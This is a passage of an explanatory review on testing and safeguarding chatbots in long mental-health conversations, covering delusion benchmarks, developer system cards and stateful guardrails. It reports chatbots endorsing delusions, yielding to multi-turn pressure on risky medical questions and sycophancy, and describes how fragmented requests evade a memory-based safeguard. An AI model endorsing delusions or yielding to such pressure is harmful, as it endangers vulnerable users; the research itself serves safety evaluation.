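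Two more formats would help. One is a live conversation with the same instruction added to each message. The other is the collected history with the chatbot's earlier replies restored and nothing else changed. If the chatbots did worse with the replies included, the replies would be the likely cause.

The gap was also absent for ChatGPT, which intervened in time in one more script live than with the collected history. Gemini intervened in time in three fewer scripts live and Doubao in seven fewer, so Doubao accounts for most of the average gap. The study's totals imply that Doubao intervened in time in at most one of its eight live conversations, and ChatGPT in at least six. With eight scripts per chatbot, only Doubao's gap is clearly more than chance. When the researchers reran two of the scripts, the first appropriate intervention came at the same turn in 14 of 18 comparisons, so a difference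 of one script means very little.

The study is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can fail to use relevant facts in its conversation history, though not all chatbots share this weakness. It is weak evidence about why the failure happens.

### Scripted users and users who answer back

Liu and colleagues use scripted users, who never react to what the chatbot says. If the chatbot asks whether they are thinking about suicide, the next message doesn't answer. If it writes something that would have calmed a real person, the scripted user still gets worse. However, fixed scripts give every chatbot the same messages, which makes comparisons fair and easy to repeat.

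Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, used longer scripts for psychosis-bench, a test of whether chatbots encourage delusions. Each of its 16 scripts has 12 turns, divided equally into four phases. The user begins with loneliness or curiosity, then forms odd beliefs, becomes convinced of them, and plans to act on them. The scripts come in pairs with the same opening. In one, the user openly states the belief and the dangerous plan, and in the other, the user disguises them as harmless requests.

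The researchers ran eight models through all 16 scripts. GPT-4o-mini scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion, from 0 for challenging it to 2 for endorsing it. For the last six turns, it also scored how much the chatbot helped with harmful plans and noted whether the chatbot urged the user to seek support.

The average score for confirming delusions was 0.91, which is close to neutral, but most replies were not neutral. The average and the standard deviation of 0.88 together imply that roughly 44% of replies challenged the delusion, 35% endorsed it, and just over a fifth were neutral. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested getting help. The models suggested help less often when users disguised their requests, in an average of 1.6 of the last six turns, compared with 2.9 when users were open.

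The Psychosis-bench paper also plots results turn by turn for its best and worst models. Claude Sonnet 4's tendency to confirm the delusion fell soon after the odd beliefs appeared, and it offered help early and kept offering it. Gemini 2.5 Flash went on confirming the delusion through the third phase and still rarely suggested help at the last turn. Each curve averages only 16 conversations with a model that is now old, and the paper reports no comparison of the judge's scores with clinicians' ratings.

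A fixed script can also stop making sense when the chatbot behaves well. In one scenario, the user sees meaning in repeating numbers and tells the chatbot, "You provide the missing context for all these 'coincidences.'" The line fits if the chatbot has been encouraging him, but if it has just explained why people notice such patterns, the user credits it with the opposite of what it wrote. Nobody knows how that affects the chatbot's next reply.

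Adaptive simulated users avoid this because they respond to what the chatbot writes. But each chatbot then has a different conversation, so one may score worse partly because its simulated user happened to push harder. Running each scenario many times averages out these chance differences, but not a simulated user's tendency to push harder in response to certain styles of reply.

Replays of real conversations, like those Moore and colleagues ran with their participants' chat logs, work well for measuring recovery because the history already contains the bad replies. They can't show whether the new model would have got into that situation itself.

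Morrin points out that fixed scripts also lose their value once developers use them for training, because a model can learn the test without becoming safer in general. The psychosis-bench scripts are public, so a high score from a newer model would be less convincing than the same score on scripts its developers had never seen.

### Scoring a reply with or without its history

The numbers scenario is about a man in psychosis who is thinking of jumping. In another exchange from it, the user asked which of London's tallest buildings are open to the public, and Gemini 2.5 Flash replied with a list of viewpoints. A judge who read only this turn would see good tourist advice and miss the earlier messages, in which the user described hearing signals and having a mission, and wrote that he needed a "much higher perspective".

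For this reason, the psychosis-bench judge reads the whole conversation up to the reply when it scores delusions and harmful help. SIM-VAIL's turn-level judge saw only one message and its reply, so it would miss a case like this one. But a judge that reads everything may change its standard as the transcript grows.

Researchers could have the judge score every reply twice, with and without the conversation history. A reply that is harmful either way is a plain failure, while one that is harmful only in context suggests that the chatbot missed what the user had revealed. If only the scores with history get worse as the conversation goes on, clinicians should read a sample of the late replies to find out whether the chatbot is missing more context or the judge's standard has shifted.

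### False alarms

A test that measures time to intervention also needs conversations in which nothing dangerous is happening. Without them, a chatbot that told every user to call a crisis line at every turn would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless and people who were merely sad might stop confiding in it.

Liu and colleagues' control scripts serve this purpose. With the collected history, chatbots correctly recognized suicide risk 19 percentage points more often than with isolated messages, but they also falsely recognized it 10 points more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from chatbots raising the alarm more readily rather than judging better. They also wrongly treated the situation as an emergency in 12% of control replies with the collected history, compared with 5% with isolated messages and 10% in live conversations. There were only four control scripts,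 so these differences could be due to chance.

A larger share of a detector's alarms would be false in use than in a test, because tests contain a much higher proportion of dangerous conversations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag 9,995, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. If two thirds of the messages were dangerous, as in a typical test, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

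Failure rates on tests don't carry over to ordinary use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found far higher failure rates on test sets than in 20,000 real conversations. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, a company with an interest in that result, but higher rates are also to be expected when test designers pick difficult cases.

### Five turns or five weeks

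In a viewpoint article, Morrin and colleagues at King's College London and elsewhere propose that mental health tests of chatbots score how a conversation develops instead of how it ends. Researchers would publish results for every turn, including when the first sign of risk appears, whether the chatbot challenges a false belief, and whether it keeps offering help after the first time. They could then estimate how many turns usually pass before the first high-risk sign, and whether a change to the chatbot delays it.

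The proposal borrows from psychotherapy research, which tracks whether trust between patient and therapist grows steadily or breaks down and gets repaired. Researchers could sort chatbot conversations by shape, much as Weilnhammer's team did with its four types of trajectory. Morrin also compares chatbot tests with the training of doctors. Examiners assess a trainee on a whole interview with an actor, which may run to dozens of turns, rather than on one scripted line.

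Morrin's main objection to current multi-turn tests is that they are too short. Many use five turns, which lets some warning signs appear while still allowing people to label every reply, but harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. The objection also applies to psychosis-bench, even though Au Yeung co-authored Morrin's article. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was over 400 times as long as a psychosis-bench script.

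Au Yeung and colleagues argue that if 12 turns are enough to produce this behaviour, longer and more realistic conversations are very probably worse. That is plausible, but their test can't show it, because a short script could either understate or overstate the risk. Compressing weeks of decline into 12 messages may make the danger easier to notice than in real life, where each day looks much like the one before. But the script may also be a harder test than real use, because most users don't escalate with every message.

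Morrin proposes checking short tests against long ones. Researchers could extend a sample of the same scenarios to several hundred turns and see whether the chatbots that do well at turn 12 still do well at turn 300. They could also score real transcripts in overlapping stretches, say turns 1 to 12, then 2 to 13, and so on. If the short tests ranked chatbots in the same order as the long ones, researchers would rarely need to run the long ones.

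Even a test of 1,000 turns would leave out the user's life between sessions. Two people can write almost the same words in very different states of mind. Morrin notes that some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose thoughts seem wildly disordered pose no danger to anyone, which is why the person should be measured as well as the text. Besides asking people about their certainty and their urge to continue, Morrin wants clinicians to report suspected cases, collect transcripts from people who consent, and link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

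Such records could show how often heavy users become ill, which Moore and colleagues' chat logs could not. They could not establish whether chatbot use causes illness, because people who are becoming unwell may start using chatbots more. To test causation, Morrin suggests supervised, low-risk experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as different levels of sycophancy. This research faces serious practical difficulties because the transcripts are extremely private and someone in crisis may not be able to give meaningful consent.

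### What developers publish

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It gave an example but no figures, so outsiders could not tell whether "long" meant 50 messages or 5,000, or how much less safe the replies became.

Two months later, OpenAI published a chart of safety by conversation length. It had built a set of long conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. These were modelled on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. According to Morrin, the test ran to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

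This chart is the only developer result described here that shows how safety changes as a conversation gets longer. It is good evidence that one widely used model became less safe in longer conversations and that an update reduced the problem. The percentage itself is less reliable, because in OpenAI's wider review of mental health replies, clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. A score above 95% therefore depends a good deal on whose standard the grader follows.

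For the same update, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives each version one score per category. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for self-harm instructions. These figures don't show where in a conversation the remaining failures occur.

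OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that these tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. Because the tests replay these conversations, they measure how well a model recovers from earlier failures more than whether it drifts into them. Their results can also differ from those in live use. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental health test, down from its predecessor's 94.4%, while early measurements among real users suggested a slight improvement, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in those measurements.

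By May 2026, OpenAI was also testing with adaptive simulated users. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says the company's standard tests score only the final reply, while the new ones score every reply and report the share that comply with its policies. For self-harm, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

This is a big improvement on scoring only the last reply, but it is still an average over turns. The card doesn't give the length of the conversations. If they had ten replies each, a violation rate of 8.7% could mean that 8.7% of the conversations failed at every turn and the rest had no failures, or that 87% contained exactly one bad reply. A survival curve would show which is closer to the truth.

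That same month, OpenAI reported that training had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 16% when the user might harm others, compared with 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the starting rate for either figure. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which the user's harmful intent is clear only from the whole conversation. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better on these tests than earlier models. The card also covers adversaries who adapt over several turns, but it plots those results against the number of attempts, and the model succeeds at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is useful for judging how long a determined adversary would need, but it doesn't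 show the turn at which a conversation goes wrong.

In December 2025, Anthropic published single-turn and multi-turn results on suicide and self-harm for the same Claude models. The replays in the last column started from real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios | Replays of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
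| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The figures are shares of appropriate responses. Opus 4.1 scores almost as high as its successor on single messages, but 30 points lower on the multi-turn scenarios and 55 points lower on the replays. This is the best published example of a difference between models that single-turn tests nearly miss. The comparison doesn't measure drift, because the multi-turn scenarios also test other skills, such as asking clarifying questions and offering help without being overbearing. None of the columns breaks the results down by turn.

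Anthropic ran a similar replay test for sycophancy, in which Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The company attributes this partly to training Opus 4.5 to push back less, because users can find constant pushback excessive. The test used a broad set of older conversations rather than only bad ones, so it is unclear how many needed correcting or what a perfect score would be.

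Anthropic's newer system cards also compare models' overall multi-turn performance. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well over several turns as Opus 4.8, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than was desirable for reducing harm. In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

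## Safeguards that follow the whole conversation

A safety filter that scores each message alone has the same limitation as a judge that reads a single turn. The filter would not flag the message when the man with the sleeping tablets mentions wine at turn 5, because it keeps no record of the tablets.

One remedy is to have the filter reread the whole transcript every time. This takes more computation as the conversation grows, and the filter may get worse in long conversations, as chatbots do. *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, an article on the US news site Straight Arrow, reports a 2026 finding by Anthropic researchers that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the actions came late in a long interaction. The alternative is a stateful safeguard, which keeps a short record of the conversation and updates it at every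 turn.

### One design, step by step

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe a safeguard of this kind. It targets what they call Conversational Risk Accumulation, in which a conversation becomes harmful although each turn would pass a filter. It runs alongside the usual filters and stores:

- **The original purpose:** an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) of what the user first wanted.
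- **Disclosures:** the facts the chatbot has given out about people, organisations and places, weighted by sensitivity.
- **Refusals:** whether each of the last few replies contained a refusal or a hedge.

After each turn, the safeguard converts this record into three numbers between 0 and 1. Drift here means how far the topic has moved from the original purpose, not a rise in unsafe replies. The disclosure number grows as the chatbot gives out more sensitive facts. The compliance trend is 0.5 when refusals are neither rising nor falling, and higher when they are becoming rarer. The default rule for combining them is

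risk = 0.35 × topic drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance trend

For a single person, the disclosure number is

disclosure = weight of disclosed facts × (share of facts disclosed)² / weight of all facts

Squaring the share makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts. Each fact has a weight of 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted.

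In an invented example, a user is trying to find out where someone lives. The safeguard tracks the person's name (0.05), employer (0.10), daily schedule (0.20) and home address (0.35), which add up to 0.70. By turn 5, the chatbot has given the name and employer, so disclosure is 0.15 × 0.5² / 0.70, or about 0.05. At turn 6 it adds the address, and disclosure rises to 0.50 × 0.75² / 0.70, or about 0.40. The other two numbers rise slightly.

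| | Weight | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic drift | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Disclosure | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Compliance trend | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **Risk** | | **0.27** | **0.46** |

The default warning level is 0.45, so the safeguard acts at turn 6. It first warns the user and asks what they are trying to do. If the risk persists, it can require extra confirmation, switch to a more cautious model and finally end the conversation. But in this example the user already has the address, because the safeguard updates its score only after the chatbot has replied. An app could avoid this by holding each reply until the safeguard has scored it.

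The weights also limit what the combined score can detect. Embeddings of unrelated texts usually have a similarity near zero, which puts topic drift at about 0.5. If a conversation had wandered completely off topic and the chatbot had stopped refusing, the score would be about 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.375. That is below the warning level, and the score would stay there unless the chatbot had also disclosed facts about people, organisations or places. A chatbot may encourage a delusion or a second sleeping tablet without disclosing any such facts. The design also has a separate warning level for each number, which might catch some of these cases.

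### How well the design detects harm

Mishra and colleagues created 1,200 artificial conversations of eight turns each. Half gradually became harmful, and the other half were matched harmless conversations on the same topics. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

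The weighted rule scored only 0.598 on the 240 conversations set aside for testing. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 90% of harmful conversations, the rule also flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless twins were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and they contained more names and places than the harmful conversations about invented targets. The researchers therefore use the rule mainly to explain alarms. For detection, they use a small neural network that takes the same three numbers and a few other features turn by turn.

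The recommended version of the network scored 0.919 both before and after another model reworded the test conversations. It falsely flagged 17.5% of the reworded harmless ones. It did much worse on kinds of attack missing from its training, averaging 0.647 when trained on four kinds and tested on a fifth. When the fifth kind was harmful requests split into innocent-looking fragments, it scored 0.259, which means it usually rated a harmful conversation as safer than a harmless one. This is a serious weakness because fragmented requests are a main reason for having a safeguard with memory.

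The network also separated 750 human-written attacks from 222 real chats with an AUROC of 0.929. A simpler version scored 0.919, but it caught only 21% of the attacks at the threshold chosen on artificial conversations. The attacks and chats came from different collections, so the network may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

The paper's main result is that a threshold of 0.492 catches every harmful test conversation without a false alarm in 1,000 ordinary chats. In the same table, a lower threshold of 0.476 catches only 90%. Raising the threshold can't catch more harmful conversations in the same data, so one of these figures must be wrong or come from different data.

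Qwen3Guard, an existing safety model that rereads the whole transcript, scored 0.997 on the human-written attacks. The running record is faster and gives a new score at every turn, but it is not more accurate. The experiments measured only detection, not whether the warnings would have made any conversation safer.

### Warning signs in the first turns

The paper estimates that the compliance trend needs at least six turns to show that a chatbot is giving in. This is often too slow, since the successful attacks in *PsychoPass* took 3.3 turns on average. That study also tested whether the opening turns predict an attack's outcome. It converted each message into an embedding, treated the conversation as a path through embedding space, and measured properties such as the path's length and how steadily it moved in one direction.

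A simple classifier using whole conversations reached an AUROC of 0.991, but almost entirely because failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit. To remove this clue, the researchers kept only attacks of at least six turns and cut them all to the same length.

| Turns the classifier could read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.61 |

Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 on the six-turn versions and 0.49, no better than guessing, on the four-turn ones. So a content filter misses some early signal, but that signal is weak. With all six turns, only about a third of the attacks the classifier flagged went on to succeed, compared with 22% of all attacks in the test.

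Every conversation in the test was an attack, so the classifier learned to separate successful attacks from failed ones, which is little help in telling an attacker from a worried patient. Judging by the totals, only about one in eight successful attacks lasted six turns, so the test left out most of the attacks that a safeguard would need to catch early.

### A classifier for patients' questions

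Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, tested a safeguard inside the conversation itself. They took 466 risky patient questions, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound, and followed each with three messages that pressed the chatbot to answer. In one version, the follow-ups were fixed in advance and used urgency, false authority and emotional appeals. In another, GPT-4o-mini read the chatbot's replies and chose its own tactics. A model judge scored each reply. The study describes four patterns:

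| Pattern | Chatbot | Attacker | Unsafe replies, turns 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance creep | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 35%, 78%, 78%, 79% |
| Diminishing returns | GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed messages | 35%, 51%, 60%, 59% |
| Pattern recognition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 32%, 28%, 11%, 4% |
| Spike and abandonment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33%, 49%, 28%, 34% |

"Compliance creep" is a misleading name, because nearly all of the rise in compliance came at turn 2. "Pattern recognition" describes an improvement in Claude's behaviour. Claude explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth, so a long history of pressure seems to have made it more careful. "Spike and abandonment" is mostly an artefact. The Claude assigned to write the attacks refused to write 54% of the turn 4 messages, and the software passed its refusals to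 the other Claude as if a patient had written them. Only the figures for the first two turns are usable.

The safeguard was a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini that read each message with the conversation so far and classified it as one of five kinds of risk or "benign". If it detected a risk, it added a tag to the message with the kind of risk and instructions for the chatbot's response. It didn't block anything or check the reply. When GPT-4o-mini attacked the chatbot, the safeguard reduced the share of unsafe replies at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%. At turn 2, 46.1% of replies were still unsafe with the safeguard.

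By turn 4, the classifier chose the right category only 48.5% of the time. These errors mattered less than one might expect because most confused one risk with another and still produced a tag; the classifier mistook only 1.5% of turn 4 messages for benign. Almost every message in the experiment therefore carried a tag, so the result is better evidence that a warning in the prompt helps than that the classifier can tell when one is needed. A fixed warning on every message might have worked just as well, but the study did not test that.

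The classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless questions. Suppose a health chatbot receives 10,000 questions, of which 100 are risky (an invented rate). With the 5.4% miss rate that Sheoran and Hao measured on single messages, the classifier would catch about 95 of the risky questions and wrongly flag 4,455 of the others, so 98% of its alarms would be false. If the errors were independent, someone who asked four harmless questions would have a 91% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Claude Sonnet was a better classifier, wrongly flagging 16% of harmless questions, but about 94% of its alarms would still be false.

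These figures may overstate how often real patients would trigger false alarms. The 100 harmless questions were general rather than medical, and they came from XSTest, a collection written to resemble dangerous requests. A false alarm also only adds a tag. How much harm that does depends on how the tag changes the answer to a harmless question, which Sheoran and Hao did not measure.

### Repeating a reminder

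If a warning in the prompt helps, giving it once may be enough. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic grounding, which repeatedly steers the chatbot back to supported claims, with a single safety instruction and with no intervention. Nine simulated users each had one 12-turn conversation under each condition, for 27 in total. Model judges scored how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

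Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did about as well as the single instruction, and the 0.03-point difference between them could easily be chance.

The 27 conversations give only nine comparisons because the same nine users appear in every condition, and nine invented users can't represent the range of real ones. The judges may also have recognised which condition they were scoring. The researchers removed the instructions from the transcripts, but a program could still identify the condition from the chatbot's style 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Twelve turns may also be too few for a single instruction to lose its effect. Repeating a reminder might only become worthwhile after hundreds of turns, and most of the worry about long conversations concerns ones of that length.

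### Remembering risk between conversations

A safeguard that tracks only the current conversation loses that context when the user starts a new one. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries for ChatGPT, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A specialised model writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

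In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates for these figures or for its single-conversation figures. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes, which can affect every later conversation that uses the stored summary. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but it doesn't show how often the system treats a harmless user as a risk.

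### Shorter conversations and abrupt endings

A company can also limit the length of conversations. Morrin recalls that Microsoft did this temporarily in 2023, after its Bing chatbot produced disturbing material late in a long session with the journalist Kevin Roose. Microsoft acknowledged that long conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

A cap on conversation length helps against drift but not against repeated exposure, because people can start a new conversation. For the two invented chatbots whose failure rates start at 0.5%, splitting 20 turns into two conversations of 10 would lower the drifting chatbot's chance of at least one failure from 66% to 43%, assuming a new conversation resets the drift. The steady chatbot's chance would remain 9.5%. A cap also doesn't prevent early failures, which were the majority in Sheoran and Hao's test.

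Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, goes further for minors by prohibiting open-ended conversations in its service for under-18s, its head of safety engineering told CNN in March 2026. Straight Arrow cites reports that the company's safety changes made its chatbots less compelling and that users were leaving. If those users move to products with weaker safeguards, the changes could protect Character.AI's users without making young people safer overall. No published research seems to have measured either effect.

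Claude can end a conversation in extreme cases. The user can't send more messages there but, according to Anthropic, can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and try again. Ending the conversation therefore won't keep a determined person away for long.

Morrin objects on clinical grounds that stopping abruptly may itself do harm, and compares a hard refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. In psychotherapy, treatment that ends too early is associated with worse outcomes, and on crisis lines an unplanned disconnection can interrupt efforts to calm the caller and arrange further help.

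Morrin concedes that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful. People who leave therapy early may already be doing worse, and a chatbot that is feeding a delusion is not a good comparison for a therapist. Allan Brooks might have been relieved if his conversation had ended earlier. A chatbot can also refuse a request without ending the conversation, as OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do when someone writes about self-harm, and this answers much of the objection. But users who find frequent interruptions intrusive may leave. Morrin's proposed experiments on chatbot settings would also compare different ways of disengaging.

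Gentler measures let users decide when to stop. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after extended use. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Straight Arrow that chatbots should offer more natural ways out of a conversation instead of ending every reply with another offer of help. That change would be easy to try, but neither idea comes with evidence that people stop sooner.

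### Handing over to a person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative for the company to alert in a crisis. When automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A trained reviewer then decides whether to send the alert. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no chat details.

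Human review should remove many of the false alarms that make automatic detection hard to use, but it takes time that someone in acute danger may not have. The feature also protects only people who set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that neither its reporter nor several other users had been told about it. The feature didn't work in voice mode, and when a user asked about it, the voice assistant at first suggested they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

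The suicide-prevention specialists NPR interviewed saw some promise in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide-prevention non-profit, said people in its focus groups had wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. A prompt from a chatbot may not overcome that belief, so the feature could miss some of the people who most need it.
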